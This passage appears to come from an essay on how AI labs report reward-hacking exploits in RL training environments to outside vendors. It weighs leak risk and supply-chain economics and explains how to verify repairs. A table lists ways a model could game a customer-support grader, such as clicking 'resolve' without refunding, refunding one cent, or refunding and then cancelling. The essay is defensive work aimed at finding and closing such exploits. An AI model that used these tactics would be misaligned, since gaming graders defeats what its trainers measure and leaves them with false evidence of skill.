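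A lab can avoid much of this by letting the vendor's engineers read trajectories only on the lab's own systems. An attack on the vendor's servers would then not expose the trajectories, but engineers could still photograph or remember what they read. OpenAI has a private platform for contractors called Feather, according to Kourabi and Patel, and Anthropic has built one for its vendors, though neither is known to show trajectories from training. If such an arrangement lowers the leak probability for full trajectories from 10% to 2% and adds $50,000 to the preparation cost, the net gain from full trajectories in the example rises from $102,000 to $452,000. Full trajectories are then a better choice than exploit reports as long as the loss from a leak is below $11.6 million. The engineers might have to work without their usual tools, and the lab would have to keep outsiders' accounts away from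 everything else on its network.

### What economic theory predicts

Arrow's paradox about selling information is that buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A lab that tried to sell exploit reports to its vendor would face this problem, but it usually doesn't need to charge, because it benefits when the next batch of environments works. The paradox matters more if the lab wants to be paid for the help its reports give to competitors. Arrow notes that buyers may go by the average value of similar information in the past, although this leads to some bad purchases. A vendor could do the same by offering a fixed discount for each fault it confirms.

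Economists have also studied leaks through a shared supplier. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) models a manufacturer that sells to competing retailers, each with some private knowledge of the market. A retailer that tells the manufacturer about strong demand loses because the manufacturer raises its price and the other retailers find out and order more. Li found that the prospect of leakage discourages retailers from sharing what they know about demand but encourages them to share their own costs. The manufacturer's response to the information discourages them from sharing either.

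Li's model fits a lab's training priorities fairly well, so its result is a good reason to hide them. A vendor that learns how badly a lab needs accounting tasks can charge more for them, and competitors may start buying accounting tasks too. The result is a weak reason to hide faults, because the model fits fault reports poorly. The manufacturer's goods in the model don't improve when a retailer shares information, but a vendor's tasks do improve when a lab reports a fault. This improvement is the whole benefit in the worked example.

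Li also asked whether the manufacturer could pay the retailers for their information. Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang's *Information Leakage in Supply Chains* gives the condition under which such payment can leave everyone at least as well off with full sharing as with none. With n retailers, the error in each retailer's information, measured relative to how much demand varies, must be no more than (n − 2)(n + 1)/2. The limit is 2 for three retailers but zero for two, so with two retailers payment works only if both know demand perfectly. Many environment vendors have one to three customers, which suggests they could seldom afford to buy labs' plans.

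In Li's model, the parties agree on what to share before anyone learns anything. Anand and Goyal (2009), in *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain*, instead let the supplier decide after it has seen an order. An established retailer knows the state of demand, and a new competitor doesn't. The supplier always tells the competitor the size of the established retailer's order, because this tends to make the competitor order more. The established retailer therefore distorts its orders. If demand, after subtracting the wholesale price, is either 100 or 200, and 200 is likely enough, a retailer that sees low demand orders about 38 units instead of 50 to convince its competitor that demand is low. The retailer can lose so much this way that it would rather not have the information, even for free. *Comment on “Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain”*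 found errors in part of this analysis, but reached qualitatively the same results with a different rule for choosing among equilibria.

Kong and colleagues retell a real case of this kind. Newbury Comics, a small American chain that was good at spotting hit records early, shared its sales data with a tracking company. It stopped sharing after a firm that managed the shelves at Wal-Mart used the data to decide what to stock there. An environment vendor is similarly tempted to tell one lab what another is interested in, hoping for a second order. Unlike Anand and Goyal's retailers, labs can sign confidentiality agreements. Kong and colleagues find that these usually prevent direct leaks but often fail to prevent indirect ones, in which a competitor works out the secret from what the supplier does. For instance, if a vendor suddenly hires 200 tax accountants, its other customers can guess that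 someone has ordered tax environments.

A different contract might remove the supplier's motive to leak. Chen and Özer (2019), in *Supply Chain Contracts That Prevent Information Leakage*, found that a simple price per unit can't do this, even with a fixed fee added. Contracts that shift some of the risk of having too much or too little stock, such as one in which the supplier buys back what the retailers don't sell, can do it, though sometimes at a considerable cost to the whole supply chain. Training tasks involve no unsold stock, so this remedy doesn't carry over. But most environment vendors are paid per task, which resembles a price per unit, so a lab should not expect that payment to make them discreet. A penalty for leaks, or the prospect of losing future orders, would give a vendor with three customers a much stronger reason not to leak.

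The theory closest to this market is in Baccara (2002), in *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms*, which appeared in a journal in 2007. In Baccara's model, firms that have invested in technology can hire outside contractors, who learn the technology and may sell it to other firms or let it slip. The results depend on how well contractors control what they know:

- If they have no control, the market splits. Technologically advanced firms never outsource, and the others always do.
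- If they have some control but not much, one contractor ends up selling information to everybody who buys it. Firms prefer this to competition between sellers, because a monopolist charges more and fewer rivals can afford the secret.
- If they have full control, every firm invests and outsources, and nobody sells information.

Baccara also cites Azoulay's finding that drug companies tend to outsource clinical trials that mainly involve collecting data and keep in-house those that need more specialist knowledge. A lab could likewise buy its spreadsheet tasks and build its own environments for AI research.

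Environment vendors probably have limited control over what they learn. Baccara's prediction of concentration fits some recent events, including the acquisition reported by Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market*, by the venture capital firm Wing, also predicts that a field of about 20 young companies will narrow to three to five leaders by 2030, but for a different reason. Wing expects labs to concentrate their spending on trusted partners, who then see new failures before other vendors do and build better environments as a result. Investors in such companies have an interest in this forecast, but it suggests that labs can use detailed feedback to reward vendors who handle it carefully.

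Other evidence fits Baccara's model less well. In the model, each firm gives one identical job to one contractor, but labs buy thousands of different tasks and can spread them over a dozen vendors, so that none learns much. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many vendors mainly to push prices down. Using many vendors also limits what any one of them can leak, though the lab then has to explain the same fault to several of them.

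### Reasons to say less even if nothing leaks

Even if a lab were certain that nothing it told a vendor would leak, it would still have reason to hide some of its acceptance checks, because a vendor that knows them can build tasks to pass them. Suppose a batch has 50 faulty tasks and the lab's check catches 40, so the other 10 reach training. The lab then gives the vendor the check, and the vendor's engineers change the 40 tasks until they pass. If the engineers have truly repaired only 20, then 30 faulty tasks reach training and the check catches none of them. This can happen even if the engineers are honest, since they may have had a deadline and stopped when the check passed.

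Labs can solve most of this problem by reporting faults in full and holding back some of the tests. A lab can explain an exploit and what the grader should have required without revealing which models it uses as attackers, what it asks them to try, or which variants it will run on the next batch. It can also have experts examine a random sample of tasks. If 30 of 500 tasks are still faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

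Secret checks gradually lose their value because every fault the lab reports gives the vendor some idea of how the lab found it. The lab should replace the checks regularly and give the old ones to the vendor to run before delivery. The vendor also needs to know what standard it has to meet to get paid. The contract can define that standard by what a sound task does, for example passing correct work and failing incorrect work. If the lab rejects a task because of a secret check, it should show the vendor the failing attempt and stop relying on that check.

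Detailed feedback could also make the vendor careless. Arrow describes how fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires, and how insurers respond by covering only part of the loss. If the lab's researchers find every fault and the lab pays for the repairs, the vendor can save money by testing less. The lab could instead require free repairs and a partial refund for faults that a cheap test would have caught, such as a grader that accepts an empty answer. A full refund for every fault would push vendors to avoid new kinds of tasks and dispute every report.

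The strongest objection to sending exploit reports is that competitors get the repair for free if the vendor has no exclusive contract. EconoTimes cites ChinaTalk's finding that vendors may adapt or reuse environments for different buyers. Suppose two competitors buy the same tasks as the lab in the worked example. The lab nets $386,000 from its reports, and each competitor saves $476,000 without doing any work. The reports are still worth sending unless each dollar a competitor saves costs the lab more than about 41 cents.

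Nobody knows the real figure, but 41 cents seems high for most faults. Competitors save the money they would have wasted on broken tasks, and they spend only part of it competing in the same field. Three labs that train different models on the same tasks will find different exploits, so if all three report them, each also gets repairs for exploits it didn't find. A lab that stays silent to spite its competitors has to buy the same broken tasks as they do. The objection is much stronger when only one competitor matters and the fault affects the skill the two labs are competing on. In that case the lab may reasonably wait, or pay for exclusivity.

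### Checking a repair

When a vendor says it has repaired a task, the lab should first replay the original exploit on both the old and new versions. The exploit should still earn its score on the old version and fail on the new one. If the lab tests only the new version, it could mistake a typo in the exploit script for a successful repair.

The next step is to try variants of the exploit, since a vendor can block one and leave similar ones open. Suppose the vendor's new grader for the customer support task that rewarded an agent for clicking "resolve" also checks for a refund. The old grader passes every attempt in this table, because each ends with a resolved ticket.

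| Attempt | Result with a good repair |
|---|---|
| Click "resolve" and do nothing else | Fail |
| Refund one cent, then click "resolve" | Fail |
| Refund the right amount to the wrong customer | Fail |
| Make the refund, click "resolve", then cancel the refund | Fail |
| Refund the full amount, then click "resolve" | Pass |
| Refund the full amount in two payments, then click "resolve" | Pass |

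A grader that checks only whether any refund was issued would stop the original exploit but miss the next three variants. The lab can send some of these variants to the vendor and keep others secret to use as checks.

If the lab saved a copy of the model after it learned the exploit, it can also run that copy on the repaired task, which the vendor can't do. The copy will attempt the old exploit and similar ones far more often than a fresh model would, so a few dozen rollouts may be enough to find a remaining weakness. The lab needs to tell the vendor only whether the repair worked and, if it didn't, which new action earned the score.

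The last two rows of the table check that a repair isn't too strict. A grader that requires exactly one payment would stop every exploit in the table but also reject a correct solution. The vendor should collect varied correct solutions, ideally from experts who haven't seen the new grader. The lab can also run the new grader on honest successes stored from training and send back only the number that failed. Even if 20 correct solutions all pass, the grader could still be rejecting as much as 14% of correct work, because a grader with that error rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

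Finally, the lab should track whether the same class of fault returns in later batches. It needs to search equally hard each time, for example by auditing 100 random tasks from each batch, because a team that checks half as many tasks will find fewer faults even if nothing has improved. In the worked example, 10% of tasks were faulty, so the first audit should find about 10. If exploit reports lead the vendor to repair 70% of the faults, the next audit should find about three. A batch that was still 10% faulty would produce three or fewer only 0.8% of the time, so the lab could be fairly confident that the reports had helped. If the lab had sent labels instead, the next audit should find about seven, and an unimproved batch would produce seven or fewer 21% of the time. The lab would have to combine results from several batches to learn whether labels help.

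The lab can replace the invented 70% in the net gain calculation with the measured share of faults repaired. It should also look at where the remaining faults occur. If they occur only in new tasks, the vendor has probably repaired the tasks it was told about but left the fault in the template or program that generates them.
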